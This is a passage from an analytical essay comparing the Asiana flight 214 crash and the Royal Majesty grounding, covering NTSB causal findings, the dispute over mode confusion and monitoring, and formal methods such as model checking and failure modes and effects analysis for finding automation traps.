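Workload also contributed. Between about 700 and 500 feet, the crew had to prompt the tower for a clearance, slow the descent and finish a checklist. Bramble pointed out that people check automation less when they have more to do by hand. But the 12 seconds of silence came after the clearance and the checklist, when the speed was already below 137 knots. By then the pilot monitoring had finished both tasks, though the pilot flying was still busy controlling the descent by hand.

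Neither workload nor fatigue can be a general explanation for the late takeovers. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had a quiet watch. He had slept for about 7 hours after his previous watch and taken a 2-hour nap before this one, and the NTSB ruled fatigue out. On flight 214, however, the NTSB found that fatigue likely degraded the crew's performance. The accident happened at about 3:30 a.m. Seoul time, and the pilot flying had slept too little just before the flight, although relief pilots had given both him and the instructor about five hours to rest on the way.

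The evidence about rank is mixed. The pilot flying deferred to his instructor, but the most junior of the three pilots spoke up repeatedly. Fifteen minutes before the accident, the instructor had asked him to watch closely and tell them immediately if he noticed anything strange. He called out the sink rate, and he had also reminded the other two of the controller's speed restriction, repeating it when they did not understand him. His warnings stopped after the sink rate came down.

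The ship's lookouts also reported what they saw, but only to the second officer, and nobody mentioned the lights when the master came to the bridge. The NTSB did not say whether rank kept the lookouts quiet or whether they thought telling the officer of the watch was enough. Either way, the second officer's explanation was enough to keep the sightings from the master, who might have judged them differently.

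### Warnings that never came

The ship's echo sounder, which measures the depth of water below the hull, could also have warned the second officer without depending on GPS or a lookout. It had a shallow-water alarm, which the navigator and chief officer said was normally set to go off at 3 meters. After the accident, investigators found the alarm set to 0.

The Royal Majesty's depth alarm was set to zero, the setting used in port to stop it from sounding continuously in shallow water. Nobody had changed it back to 3 meters after leaving. The ship then spent more than a day over deep ocean, where the alarm would have been silent at either setting, so the mistake made no difference until the ship reached the shoals.

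The ship's hull extended 19 feet 6 inches below the surface, so an alarm set to 3 meters under the keel should have sounded in water less than about 29 feet deep. The ship crossed several such areas in the hour before the grounding. The NTSB concluded that the alarm would have sounded several times, the first perhaps as long as 40 minutes before the grounding. It based that estimate on Davis Bank, a shoal with 15 to 40 feet of water about 8 miles southeast of the grounding site. The ship had averaged 13.9 knots since noon, and at that speed 8 miles takes about 35 minutes, so 40 is at the upper end. The second officer could also have pressed a button to display the depth on his console.

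The traffic lanes followed a deep-water route, so the officer would have found a shallow-water alarm hard to explain away. The alarm would probably have prevented the grounding, but this is less certain than that it would have sounded. The NTSB estimated only when the warning would have come. The officer had already dismissed other good evidence, and he could have silenced the alarm.

If the wake-up function had been available in HOLD on flight 214, it would have added power by itself, as well as warning the crew, about 20 seconds before impact. This would have been at about 11:27:30, three or four seconds before the pilot monitoring said "it's low". According to ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*, Bramble said the crew would have landed safely if they had properly re-engaged the autothrottle. He did not specify in that statement how late they could have done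 so.

### Time available and time used

The accidents took place on such different time scales that the times before impact are easier to compare than the clock times:

| | Flight 214 | Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Function lost | 11:26:33, when HOLD engaged (77 seconds before) | 13:12 on June 9, when satellite positions stopped for good (33 hours 13 minutes before) |
| First contrary sign, apart from the mode display | About 11:27:16, when the speed fell below 137 knots with the levers at idle (34 seconds before) | Evening of June 9, when a comparison with Loran-C would have shown a clear difference (about a day before) |
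| First contrary sign that someone reported | 11:27:34, "it's low" (17 seconds before) | Soon after 20:30, the high red lights (almost 2 hours before) |
| Last moment when action would have worked | Probably between 11:27:30 and 11:27:42 (20 to 9 seconds before) | Not established, but probably some minutes before 22:25 |
| Takeover | Between 11:27:43 and 11:27:45, by adding thrust (7 to 5 seconds before) | About 22:20, by manual steering (5 minutes before) |
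| Impact | 11:27:50 | 22:25 |

Flight 214's last chance to avoid the crash came between 11:27:30 and 11:27:42, assuming that power from the wake-up function at 11:27:30 would have been enough. The NTSB established that the airplane could not complete a go-around from below 100 feet, which it reached at 11:27:42. The ship's last chance is even less certain because it depended on how quickly the ship could turn or stop and whether it could find deep water among the shoals. When the master left the bridge at 22:10, the ship was still about 3.5 miles from where it grounded.

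Flight 214's crew had about 26 seconds from when the airplane's speed fell below 137 knots to when it reached 100 feet. The Royal Majesty's officers had more than a day, and could have found the error with one careful comparison at any hourly plot.

### Knowing and acting

The crew of flight 214 recognized the problem late, then delayed again before acting. According to the NTSB, they knew at about 200 feet that the airplane was low and slow but did not begin a go-around until it was below 100 feet.

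Rosenkrans reports that the pilot monitoring did not detect the low airspeed for about 17 seconds, and the pilot flying for at least 24. If both periods began when the speed fell below 137 knots, the first ended at about the time of the remark "it's low" and the second just after the chimes. On that assumption, the pilot monitoring recognized the problem first, and the pilot flying recognized it after he had raised the nose.

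Plane & Pilot reports that the instructor said he saw four red lights at about 200 feet and thought the autothrottle might not be working. If so, he suspected the right cause about 10 seconds before he pushed the levers. He gave this account after the accident, when he knew the cause, but it is consistent with the words "it's low" at 11:27:34.

The airplane reached 100 feet 8 seconds after those words. The pilot monitoring took at least 9 seconds to start adding thrust and 14 to call for a go-around. If he had pushed the thrust levers forward as he said those words, the engines would have begun to accelerate when the airplane was near 200 feet. These figures alone don't show whether it would have cleared the seawall.

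Bramble suggested that the crew delayed because they were surprised, their communication was not standard, and each pilot believed the other was responsible for starting the go-around, possibly because the airline's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority. If each expected the other to act, both could recognize the danger and still wait. An instructor also has a reason to hesitate, because a trainee learns by making corrections himself. The NTSB noted that this was the pilot monitoring's first flight as an instructor supervising a trainee, and that he had never practiced the role on an airline flight with an experienced instructor watching.

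There was hardly any delay of this second kind on the Royal Majesty. Once the master saw Nantucket on the radar, he checked the chart and gave a rudder order within minutes. The second officer also reacted immediately when the ship veered, but he took over only the steering. He still did not know where the ship was, because the automation had stopped measuring its position. A pilot on flight 214 could correct the speed by pushing the levers forward without understanding why it had fallen, but an officer on the Royal Majesty had to know where the deep water was before he could steer for it.

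## Was misunderstood automation the cause, or poor basic monitoring?

The pilots of flight 214 could have saved the airplane by pushing the thrust levers forward in time, whether or not they knew that the autothrottle was in HOLD. Boeing based its case on that point after the accident. Asiana agreed that its pilots should have watched the speed, but argued that the airplane had led them to believe its speed was being controlled automatically. The same question applies to the Royal Majesty, because its officers could have found their error with ordinary seamanship, without knowing anything about the GPS receiver's modes.

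### What the NTSB called a cause

For flight 214, the NTSB named four things as the probable cause:

- the crew's "mismanagement of the airplane's descent" on the visual approach;
- the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control" by the pilot flying;
- the crew's "inadequate monitoring of airspeed";
- the crew's "delayed execution of a go-around" after they knew that the airplane was too low and too slow.

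It listed five contributing factors:

- the complexities of the autothrottle and autopilot flight director systems, "inadequately described in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's pilot training", which made mode error more likely;
- the crew's nonstandard communication and coordination in using those systems;
- the pilot flying's inadequate training in planning and flying visual approaches;
- the instructor's inadequate supervision of him;
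- fatigue, which likely degraded the crew's performance.

For the Royal Majesty, the NTSB also gave a probable cause in four parts:

- the "overreliance" of the watch officers on the bridge system's automated features;
- the failure of Majesty Cruise Line to see that its officers had adequate training in those features and in what they meant for running the bridge;
- "deficiencies in the design and implementation" of the bridge system and in the procedures for operating it;
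- the second officer's "failure to take corrective action" when several signs showed that the ship was off course.

The contributing factors were inadequate international standards, both for training officers on ships with such systems and for designing, installing and testing the systems.

| | Flight 214 | Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew did or failed to do | Probable cause and contributing | Probable cause |
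| The company's training | Contributing | Probable cause |
| The equipment's design | Contributing, as complexity that Boeing and Asiana described badly | Probable cause |
| International standards | Not named | Contributing |

The NTSB included the mode error on flight 214, the "unintended deactivation", among its four causes, although it may seem to have treated the automation as secondary. According to Rosenkrans, the NTSB investigator Bramble said that the probable cause statement was structured to name four failures of human performance in the order they happened. Bramble added a fifth that the statement only implies, the crew's failure to detect the pilot flying's error. The contributing factors mostly explain why these failures occurred, so on this reading the division between probable cause and contributing factors doesn't rank them by importance.

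The Royal Majesty statement does not follow that pattern, because it lists training and design in the probable cause alongside the officers' conduct. Since the two statements are also 17 years apart, the difference in how they rank design is weak evidence that the NTSB thought worse of the ship's equipment than of the airplane's. A stronger reason to judge the ship's equipment more harshly is that the 777 worked as its designers intended, while the NACOS 25 accepted the kind of faulty position its designers had expected it to detect.

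### What Asiana and Boeing argued

Asiana and Boeing both filed submissions with the NTSB, which released them on March 31, 2014. The companies nearly agreed about the crew's conduct. According to *Asiana*, an Associated Press report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the airline conceded that the probable cause was a "failure to monitor and maintain a minimum safe airspeed" and that the crew should have gone around. Boeing concluded that the crew had failed to "monitor and control airspeed, thrust level and glide path". The companies disagreed about whether the airplane's design had also contributed.

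Asiana mainly claimed that the pilots "reasonably believed" the autothrottle would keep the airplane fast enough, as paraphrased in *Asiana Crash Investigators Point to Pilot Mismanagement, Confusion in SFO Incident* (Lowy and Mendoza, 2014). The airline said the autothrottle should have kept maintaining the speed after the change to HOLD, or that a sound should at least have alerted the crew that it had stopped. According to AINonline's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014), the airline also complained that inconsistencies in the autothrottle's logic had disabled the minimum-speed protection and that the low-speed alert came too late for a recovery during an approach.

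The recorded times support the complaint about the alert. After the chimes, presumably the alert's audible part, the crew had 2.3 seconds to understand them and act before the airplane was too low to complete a go-around. The NTSB noted that the alert was meant to help crews avoid a stall in cruising flight, and that an alert for approaches may need to account for height and engine response time.

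Boeing could answer that the speed had already been below 137 knots for about 23 seconds when the chimes sounded. Its submission cited "numerous cues", visual and tactile, that the speed was falling, the thrust was wrong and the airplane was sinking below its path. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) reports that Boeing also argued the crew should have recognized at 500 feet that the approach did not meet the required standards. Boeing also said the pilots' departures from procedure had created the condition in which the autothrottle did not resume control of the speed. This is a strong case because pilots can recognize all of these cues without knowing anything about modes such as HOLD and SPD.

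Asiana also pointed out in its submission that test pilots had trouble landing from the same conditions in simulators, KQED reported. If these were the tests that started from 5 miles out, they support Boeing's case at least as much as Asiana's, because they show that the crew already had reason to abandon the landing before the autothrottle went into HOLD.

Boeing's argument about the design is weaker. Boeing said in its submission that the airplane's systems were "functioning as expected" and "did not contribute to the accident" (Claims Journal, 2014). The first claim was hardly in dispute, and Cox, the NTSB's own investigator, also wrote that the automation worked exactly as designed. But the second claim does not follow from the first, since a system can work as designed and still mislead its users. Cox adds that all three pilots told investigators they had expected the autothrottle to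 engage by itself and hold the selected speed.

When the NTSB named the autoflight system's complexities as a contributing factor, Boeing said it "respectfully disagrees". *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* (Thomas, 2014) reproduces the company's statement, which cited over 200 million flight hours and more than 55 million safe landings across several models that use the system. Those numbers are good evidence that the design rarely leads to a crash, but little evidence of whether pilots understood it, because hardly any of those landings would have required a pilot to know what HOLD does with the autopilot off.

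Asiana accepted the NTSB's findings but described one of them selectively. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* reports that the airline welcomed the conclusion that Boeing's training and operational manuals had described the systems inadequately. In the same sentence, the NTSB had said the same about Asiana's own pilot training.

Money was at stake in the wording of the findings. A lawyer for crash victims told the newspaper that the findings supported the view that the crew's mismanagement began with confusion over Boeing's throttles, and his firm said they could help resolve pending claims. Claims Journal reported that interested groups had met with board members in the weeks before the vote, and it described such lobbying as common before major findings.

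### Robert Sumwalt and "crew competency"

At the NTSB's hearing, board member Robert Sumwalt said he did not believe the accident was about "crew competency". He thought the pilot flying had expected the airplane to do something it was not designed to do. The best evidence for this view came from people outside the cockpit. FlightGlobal reports that the pilot's ground instructor told investigators about three instances of the autothrottle not maintaining speed, and said that he "still didn't understand it". AIN instead describes the three instances as cases in which other pilots had been confused. The NTSB also asked the head of training at a large 777 operator whether crews knew that the autothrottle would not wake up in HOLD during a flight level change, and was told, "I don't think it was widely known at all."

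John Cox, a safety consultant and former airline pilot (not the NTSB's Roger Cox), took a different view. "Asiana has a point," he told Lowy and Mendoza, but he said that highly automated airplanes in general have conditions like this one, and that the industry had known about them and trained for them for many years. He and the head of training appear to disagree about a fact. A survey of 777 pilots before the accident could have shown how many knew about this particular exception. Sumwalt cited only a handful of interviews, but it was the interviewees' job to know, so their answers are more worrying than the same answers from new pilots would be.

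Sumwalt's point and Boeing's can both be true. Competent pilots can monitor badly on one approach, and a widely shared misunderstanding of the automation explains why they might have. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, combined the two explanations when he said the crew "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand".

Much of the disagreement between the companies was therefore over wording. They accepted the same recorded speeds, mode changes and late go-around, but argued over whether to call the design a cause. Three questions were about evidence: how many pilots misunderstood HOLD, whether a crew could have used the low-speed alert in time, and whether this crew would have watched the speed more closely if they had known that nothing was controlling it. The NTSB had reasonable evidence on the first two. Nobody can observe what this crew would have done,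 but Bramble's point that expectation drives a pilot's visual scan makes it more likely that they would have watched more closely.

### Does "overreliance" explain anything?

Hart's word "over-relied" and the "overreliance" in the Royal Majesty finding are open to a different objection. Sidney Dekker, who wrote the human-factors report on the 737 crash near Amsterdam, and several colleagues have argued that words like "overreliance" and "complacency" rename the outcome without explaining it. Dekker and Margareta Lützhöft applied this criticism to the Royal Majesty in *On Your Watch: Automation on the Bridge*.

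Blaming the Royal Majesty's grounding on the officers' overreliance on the GPS is circular, because the grounding is also the evidence that they relied on it too much. If the antenna cable had held, the same officers could have stood the same watches in the same way, the ship would have reached Boston on time, and nobody would have investigated their reliance on the GPS.

Parts of the NTSB's reasoning are open to this criticism. It concluded that the officers "may have believed" the GPS was reliable enough to make a second source of position unnecessary. Husemann and colleagues, at the University of Bielefeld, called this an assumption, perhaps made to explain why the officers did not follow standard procedure. They found a similar weakness in the conclusion that the officers' training was inadequate. If good training means that officers can deal with malfunctions, then training is inadequate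 by definition whenever they fail to deal with one. However, the NTSB also had evidence about the training that did not depend on the grounding, such as the lack of any curriculum or exam.

The officers' testimony also showed that they relied on the GPS, and it would have shown this even if the ship had arrived safely. The navigator testified that all the positions he plotted on the voyage came from the GPS, and the second officer said it was not his practice to check the GPS against Loran-C. These practices fell short of a standard that existed before the accident, that an officer should use at least two independent sources of position. Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C receiver took a few steps and probably about a minute. With 1,509 people aboard, the check was worth making even if the GPS failed only once in several years. "Overreliance" fairly describes how the officers navigated, but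 it does not explain why three trained officers navigated that way.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offer part of an answer by treating complacency as something researchers can measure. In a typical experiment, people do some tasks by hand while a machine does another, and researchers count how many of the machine's failures the people miss. This avoids the circular reasoning of inferring complacency from the accident it is supposed to explain. Rosenkrans reports that Bramble defended the NTSB's language in the same way, saying that decades of research supported the link between manual workload and poor monitoring, and that practice and training do not easily remove it.

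This reply works much better for flight 214 than for the Royal Majesty. The effect appears when people are busy, as the pilots were while flying by hand in the last minute and a half. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had a quiet watch, so the laboratory finding about workload does not explain his behavior, and automation bias fits it better.

Dekker's side and the experimenters use different vocabulary, but both accept that people check a reliable machine less often. They disagree about whether naming that tendency explains a particular accident. It does so only if there is some independent evidence of what the crew checked and what else they had to do at the time. The NTSB had more evidence of the crew's checks for the Royal Majesty, and more evidence of the crew's other tasks for Asiana 214.

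### What mode confusion leaves unexplained

Flight 214's approach was unstable at 500 feet because the thrust was at idle and the plane was descending too fast. Mode confusion helps explain why the crew accepted the idle thrust, since a working autothrottle would also have kept the levers near idle until about that height, but it does not explain why they accepted a descent rate above Asiana's limit, which applied regardless of what the autothrottle was doing.

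Deference to the instructor may explain part of the failure to go around. The pilot flying told investigators that he felt only the instructor had the authority to abandon the landing, and Thomas quotes him as saying that in Korean culture it was very hard for someone at a lower level even to think about it. But Asiana's submission said that any pilot "can and should call for a go-around" without penalty. Thomas also quotes Najmedin Meshkati, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who called the cockpit interaction a textbook example of cultural factors. The NTSB did not include culture in either part of its finding. Deference cannot explain why the instructor also waited, since he had the authority under either view of the rules.

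The airspeed was in plain view throughout. The pilots might have looked at it less because they misunderstood the autothrottle, but pilots monitor their speed to catch such mistakes. The pilot flying could have recognized that the speed was decaying and added power without understanding HOLD. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have done so, and trimmed the airplane better, if he had had more opportunity to fly the 777 by hand in training.

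Poor monitoring alone does not fully explain the flight 214 accident either, because it does not account for why the speed fell. With the autothrottle in SPD mode, the same inattentive crew would probably have landed safely. The accident required both the misunderstanding of the automation and the poor monitoring.

The second officer's report of the BB buoy is the hardest fact for the mode-confusion account of the Royal Majesty accident to explain. His belief in the GPS explains why he thought the ship had passed the buoy, but not why he told the master he had *seen* it. An honest officer with the same false belief would have said that he had not found the buoy but that the GPS showed the ship on track. The master's standing orders required that report, and it would have given the master a reason to look for himself. *WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (Heidieker, Hoffmann and colleagues,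 2003) states that the officer was lying and notes that he cannot have seen any buoy that could have been BB. His later explanation, that the radar might not have reflected it, is also hard to reconcile with a sighting.

### Necessary for the accident, or to blame for it

Heidieker and colleagues, like Husemann, belonged to the Bielefeld group led by Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the causal analysis of accidents. The group's graph of causes has 67 nodes, built from about 100 facts in the NTSB's report. Each arrow marks a necessary factor, and the graph has no way to show fault.

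The group then compared the graph with the NTSB's 22 conclusions and found that eight contained deontic judgments, which are claims about what someone should have done. One was that STN Atlas should have programmed the NACOS 25 to read the status bits. Husemann and colleagues point out that IBM did not program it to read them either. The difference is that STN Atlas supplied the equipment and IBM had nothing to do with it, and a judgment about responsibility needs that extra premise. The group did not object to the NTSB making such judgments, because its job is to recommend improvements, but insisted that they do not obviously follow from the causes alone.

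Asking the same two questions about several facts makes the distinction clearer. The last two rows apply the test to flight 214, which crashed ten years after the Bielefeld work.

| Fact | Would the accident have happened without it? | Who was at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The GPS antenna cable separated | No | Not established, though someone had run the cable where people walked |
| The NACOS 25 did not read the status bits | Probably not | STN Atlas, according to the NTSB |
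| The depth alarm was at 0 meters | Probably not | The officers who left it there |
| The second officer falsely reported the BB buoy | Uncertain, because it depends on what the master would have done | The second officer |
| One flight director stayed on | Probably not | Hardly anyone, since the manuals did not mention its effect |
| The crew did not go around at 500 feet | No | The pilots, under Asiana's rules |

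The cable failure was as necessary to the accident as anything in the table, and it may have been nobody's fault. The false report is the clearest case of personal fault, but its effect on the outcome is the least certain. Heidieker and colleagues observed that only the second officer had obviously faced discipline. The chief officer had also failed to make the required check against Loran-C and had identified the BA buoy against the glare of the sun, but the NTSB examined his decisions less closely.

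The group mainly criticized the NTSB for omitting the depth alarm from its probable cause. They considered whether "overreliance" might cover the alarm, but decided it did not because the alarm was hardly integrated with the rest of the bridge system. The omission is odd, since the NTSB had concluded that the alarm would have alerted the second officer and that the situation "could have been corrected". Husemann and colleagues took this to mean that the alarm would have prevented the grounding, which is a stronger claim than the NTSB made.

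Their method does not exclude fault entirely. The depth alarm matters because nobody set it to 3 meters. Nobody dropped an anchor that evening either, and the ship would not have reached the shoal if somebody had. To exclude the many omissions like this, the group includes an omission in the graph only if it breaks a procedure, so a rule about what the officers should have done helps decide what counts as a cause.

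## Could the two traps have been found in advance?

Investigators found both traps by studying the accidents. Designers can also search a machine for modes likely to mislead its users before an accident happens. An ordinary engineering method would probably have exposed the ship's trap. The 777's trap was harder to find by analysis, but a test pilot encountered the same logic on another Boeing model three years before flight 214.

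### Comparing the machine with the user's belief

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, set out a way to search for mode confusion by computer. An analyst writes one description of the machine and another of what a plausible user believes about it. Each description lists a set of states and the events that lead from one state to another. A program then applies the same events to both, in every possible order, and looks for a point where they differ in a way that matters. Computer scientists call this exhaustive search model checking. When the program finds such a difference, it prints the sequence of events that led to it.

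The usual alternative is to have test pilots fly a prototype or simulator. A test pilot is much more like an airline pilot than a list of states is, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, recommended using model checking in addition to such tests.

His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew, in an MD-88, was climbing to 5,000 feet. The captain had set that altitude, which armed a "capture" function to level the airplane off there. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot changed by itself to a mode for leveling off smoothly, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to adjust the rate of climb, and this cancelled the leveling mode. With the capture function already disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb.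 "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said, and the airplane leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby assumed that a pilot who has armed the capture function believes it will stay armed until the airplane reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. His program took 0.24 seconds to find the sequence that had surprised the captain.

The researchers Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this problem by examining a formal description by hand, and proposed a repair. When Rushby tried the repair in his own model, the program found a new problem. A pilot who paused the climb with the altitude hold button would disarm the capture function without expecting to. Rushby undid that part of the repair, and the program found a third problem, involving a second press of the capture button. After one more change, the two descriptions agreed in all seven states the model could reach.

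The later findings are better evidence for the method than the first, because Rushby already knew about the first when he built the model. However, he wrote that he had no idea whether his description matched the real autopilot, so the later problems may exist only in the model.

### Five states of flight 214

As an illustration, a model with five states is enough to reproduce the trap on flight 214. The pilot's belief and the airplane's actual logic can each be put in one sentence:

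- Pilot: the speed is held whenever the autothrottle is switched on.
- Airplane: the speed is held if the autothrottle is in SPD, or if the autopilot is on and in FLCH SPD.

The program would look for any state in which the speed is held according to the first sentence but not according to the second.

| Event | Modes afterward | What is holding the speed | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed and SPD, autopilot on | Autothrottle | Speed is held |
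| Pilot selects FLCH SPD | FLCH SPD and THR, autopilot on | Autopilot | Speed is held |
| Pilot switches the autopilot off | FLCH SPD and THR, autopilot off | Nothing automatic | Speed is held |
| Pilot pulls the levers to idle | FLCH SPD and HOLD, autopilot off | Nothing automatic | Speed is held |
| Pilots turn both flight directors off | SPD, autopilot off | Autothrottle | Speed is held |

The last event did not happen on flight 214, because one flight director stayed on. The pilot's column never changes because nobody switches the autothrottle off. The disagreement begins when the autopilot goes off, one step before the autothrottle enters HOLD, and becomes dangerous once the thrust levers are at idle.

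The program would also find a shorter route to the trap. In an ordinary FLCH SPD descent, the autothrottle is already in HOLD while the autopilot holds the speed, so switching the autopilot off leaves neither system controlling the speed. This route does not need a selected altitude above the airplane or a pilot pulling the thrust levers back against the autothrottle, which suggests that the trap could arise without the unusual events at San Francisco.

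A designer could use the same model to compare repairs. If the wake-up function had worked in HOLD, the airplane would still have slowed below the selected speed, so the belief represented in the model would still have been false. But the passengers' lives depended on the pilot flying's other belief, that the function would always protect him, and this repair would have made that belief true.

The NTSB could draw on the pilot's interviews when it wrote of his "faulty mental model" of the automation. An analyst working before the accident would have had to guess what pilots believed. Rushby suggested several ways to do this, and their results for the 777 would have differed.

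One way to look for such traps in advance is to treat the operating manual as the user's belief and compare it with the machine. This would probably have found no mismatch in the wake-up function, because the description in Boeing's manual was hard to learn from but not wrong.

Another method starts from the manual and leaves out whatever pilots rarely use, because research by Denis Javaux and Peter Polson suggested that people unconsciously simplify their mental models in this way. The exceptions to the wake-up function would have been among the first details omitted. An analyst could therefore have arrived at a model very close to what the pilot flying believed without meeting him.

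Rushby also proposed checking a pilot's mental model of one airplane against the next airplane he will fly, to find what his conversion training should stress. The pilot flying Asiana 214 had previously flown the Airbus A320. On the closely related A321, pulling the thrust levers to idle disconnects the autothrottle and sounds a chime. A comparison with the 777 would have revealed that its autothrottle changes to HOLD silently, although there is no evidence that the pilot was waiting for a chime.

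### Two states on one console

Finding the ship's trap takes an even smaller model. The receiver had two modes, satellite positioning and dead reckoning. The officers' console looked the same in both, so they could not have worked out the mode from the console alone. Remembering their own actions would not have helped either, because a broken cable had changed the mode.

According to Rushby, Degani and Michael Heymann described a similar situation in an autopilot then in use, where pilots could not accurately predict the effects of some of their own actions. Training can solve a problem like this only if it teaches people to look elsewhere for the missing information. On the Royal Majesty, the chart room screen distinguished the two modes, so a simple rule ("if it shows DR, do not trust the position") would have worked for an officer who included that screen in his checks.

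In *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, Degani calls an interface correct only if it neither hides critical information nor misrepresents the machine's mode. He writes that the connection between the GPS receiver and the autopilot did not meet this standard. He adds that the techniques for checking what a machine shows its user also work for checking what one machine sends another.

This second kind of check avoids the main difficulty with flight 214 because the analyst does not have to guess what anyone believed. The NACOS 25 took the place of the user, and its program contained the false assumption that anything labeled as GPS came from satellites. Comparing the two products' specifications could have exposed the mismatch that arose when the receiver changed to dead reckoning. But different companies had made the receiver and the autopilot, and someone would have needed both specifications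 and a reason to compare them.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a simpler method that requires no theory of what users believe. Engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each can fail. For each failure, they work out how it would affect the neighboring parts and the whole system, and how anyone would find out. The NTSB noted that designers of aircraft and spacecraft are typically required to do this.

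A few lines of such an analysis for the ship's GPS signal might have looked like this:

| Failure | What the receiver sends | What an officer at the console would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The ship's structure blocks part of the signal | Positions that jump about | The position-fix alarm and a jumping map |
| The antenna cable's two conductors touch | Nothing | A notice that the autopilot is using its own dead reckoning |
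| One of the conductors breaks | Dead-reckoned positions | Nothing |

The last entry is the silent failure that grounded the ship. The NTSB concluded that an FMEA "would probably have disclosed the shortcomings of the system's components". It thought the analysis could have shown that the system needed to compare positions from independent receivers, that the receiver should not have had the inputs for dead reckoning, and that the autopilot needed to read the status bits.

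The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how far the engineers would have followed each failure. A hurried analyst could have written that the receiver falls back on dead reckoning and shows "DR" on its screen, then moved on to the next part. To find the trap, the analyst would have had to follow the failure through to the autopilot and the alarm, and notice that the alarm compared two estimates made from the same instruments.

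He would also have needed to know what equipment the ship had. STN Atlas had designed the NACOS 25 for six Baltic ferries and did not know that this ship's receiver would fall back on dead reckoning, so an FMEA done at its factory would probably have missed the problem. The NTSB wanted a second analysis once a ship's equipment was final, if the first had not covered all the variations. It also wanted STN Atlas to recommend a final analysis to every customer, because installations often differed.

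An FMEA would have been much less useful for the 777. No part of flight 214's autothrottle failed, so a list of failed parts would not have included the change to HOLD. Analysts can add human errors to the list, but a pilot pulling the levers to idle would hardly have looked like an error, since HOLD existed to let pilots do that.

### Harmless mismatches and hindsight

The results of a formal comparison depend heavily on what the analyst decides to compare. The model of flight 214 represents *whether* anything automatic is holding the speed. If it represented *what* is holding the speed, the pilot's belief would already be false when he selects FLCH SPD, because he would believe the autothrottle was holding the speed when the autopilot was. That mistake is harmless with the autopilot on. A search of a complete autoflight system could find a great many mismatches like this, and someone would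 have to decide which were worth fixing.

Even the mismatch that mattered could have looked harmless to a designer. In an ordinary FLCH SPD descent with the autopilot off, a pilot who followed the flight director's guidance would control the speed himself, whatever he believed about the autothrottle. A designer would have needed some imagination to foresee a pilot who ignored that guidance with the engines at idle and also didn't watch his speed.

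The five-state model is small because the investigation had already shown which facts mattered. An analyst in the 1990s would have had to choose from all the airplane's modes and everything pilots might believe about them. Rushby's own models had only 7 to 14 states. He pointed out that programs in other fields routinely search tens of millions of states, and that an analyst can leave out details such as the exact altitude. But formal checking still handles very large systems less well than simulation does, and a model that leaves out speeds and times would give the same result whether the crew had an hour to notice the problem or 77 seconds.

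The method also does not cover attention. Rushby acknowledged that it could not reveal problems caused by excessive demands on an operator, which were a large part of the last minute and a half of flight 214. He modeled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief about the capture function flip at random. A light showing whether the function was armed solved the problem only if the pilot looked at it before every action. The crews of flight 214 and the Royal Majesty had broadly similar indications but did not register them.

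Rushby first presented this work in 1999, four years after the 777 entered service, so Boeing could not have used his version of the method in the original design, though it could have used it on later models. Other researchers were developing similar methods. *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, by Lüttgen and Carreno, exam

ines a flight guidance system as part of a NASA program and compares model checking with theorem proving, in which software helps construct a logical proof about the design. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, by Crow and Javaux (2000), looks for mode confusion in systems that are still being designed, when changes are cheapest. Engineers have also built their own software to check the mode logic of flight guidance systems. Checking that logic alone can show that a system meets its requirements, but not whether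 pilots will understand it.

### The 787 test flight and the regulators

A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pilot discovered the problem by accident during a test flight of the Boeing 787 in 2010. He had started a flight level change when he had to avoid other traffic. The autothrottle went to HOLD and the speed began to fall. Stephen Boyd, an FAA manager, told the NTSB's hearing that the pilot noticed and let it continue to "see what would happen". The pilot expected the autothrottle to wake up, but "it was already awake," Boyd said, according to FlightGlobal. The pilot eventually added thrust himself.

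Only an unplanned interruption revealed the exception, which illustrates Rushby's point that test pilots can cover few sequences. The pilot was also watching his speed, so he was not in danger when he discovered the exception.

In 2011 the FAA "strongly encouraged" Boeing to make the wake-up function available in all of the 787's modes, according to Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change*. The European regulator, EASA, had also commented on the function. The FAA's request became public in detail only in 2014, through Asiana's submission to the NTSB. The request was real, although Asiana had an obvious interest in finding it.

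Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash* reports that Boeing publicly defended the system, including HOLD, as designed so that pilots would ultimately be in charge of the aircraft, a principle it had followed for more than 30 years on five models, including the 777 and 787. The principle is a good reason for HOLD itself, since a pilot who moves the levers does not want motors pushing them back. It is a weaker reason for leaving HOLD without the wake-up function. Disconnecting the autothrottle with its switch is an even clearer choice to control the thrust manually, yet Boeing let the function override that choice when the airplane became too slow.

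The regulators' concern was about the 787, so they had not predicted the crash of Asiana 214, which was a 777. But the two airplanes had similar cockpits and a common type rating, and Boeing used the same autothrottle logic on both. The FAA also encouraged the change without requiring it, and the request may not have stood out in 2011 if Boeing was considering many others. It should still have attracted attention, because the logic had surprised a professional test pilot and airline pilots were unlikely to understand it better than he did.

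### An Airbus near Paris in 2012

Other manufacturers' airplanes had comparable traps. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, describes an incident on an Air France Airbus A321 on July 20, 2012, almost a year before flight 214.

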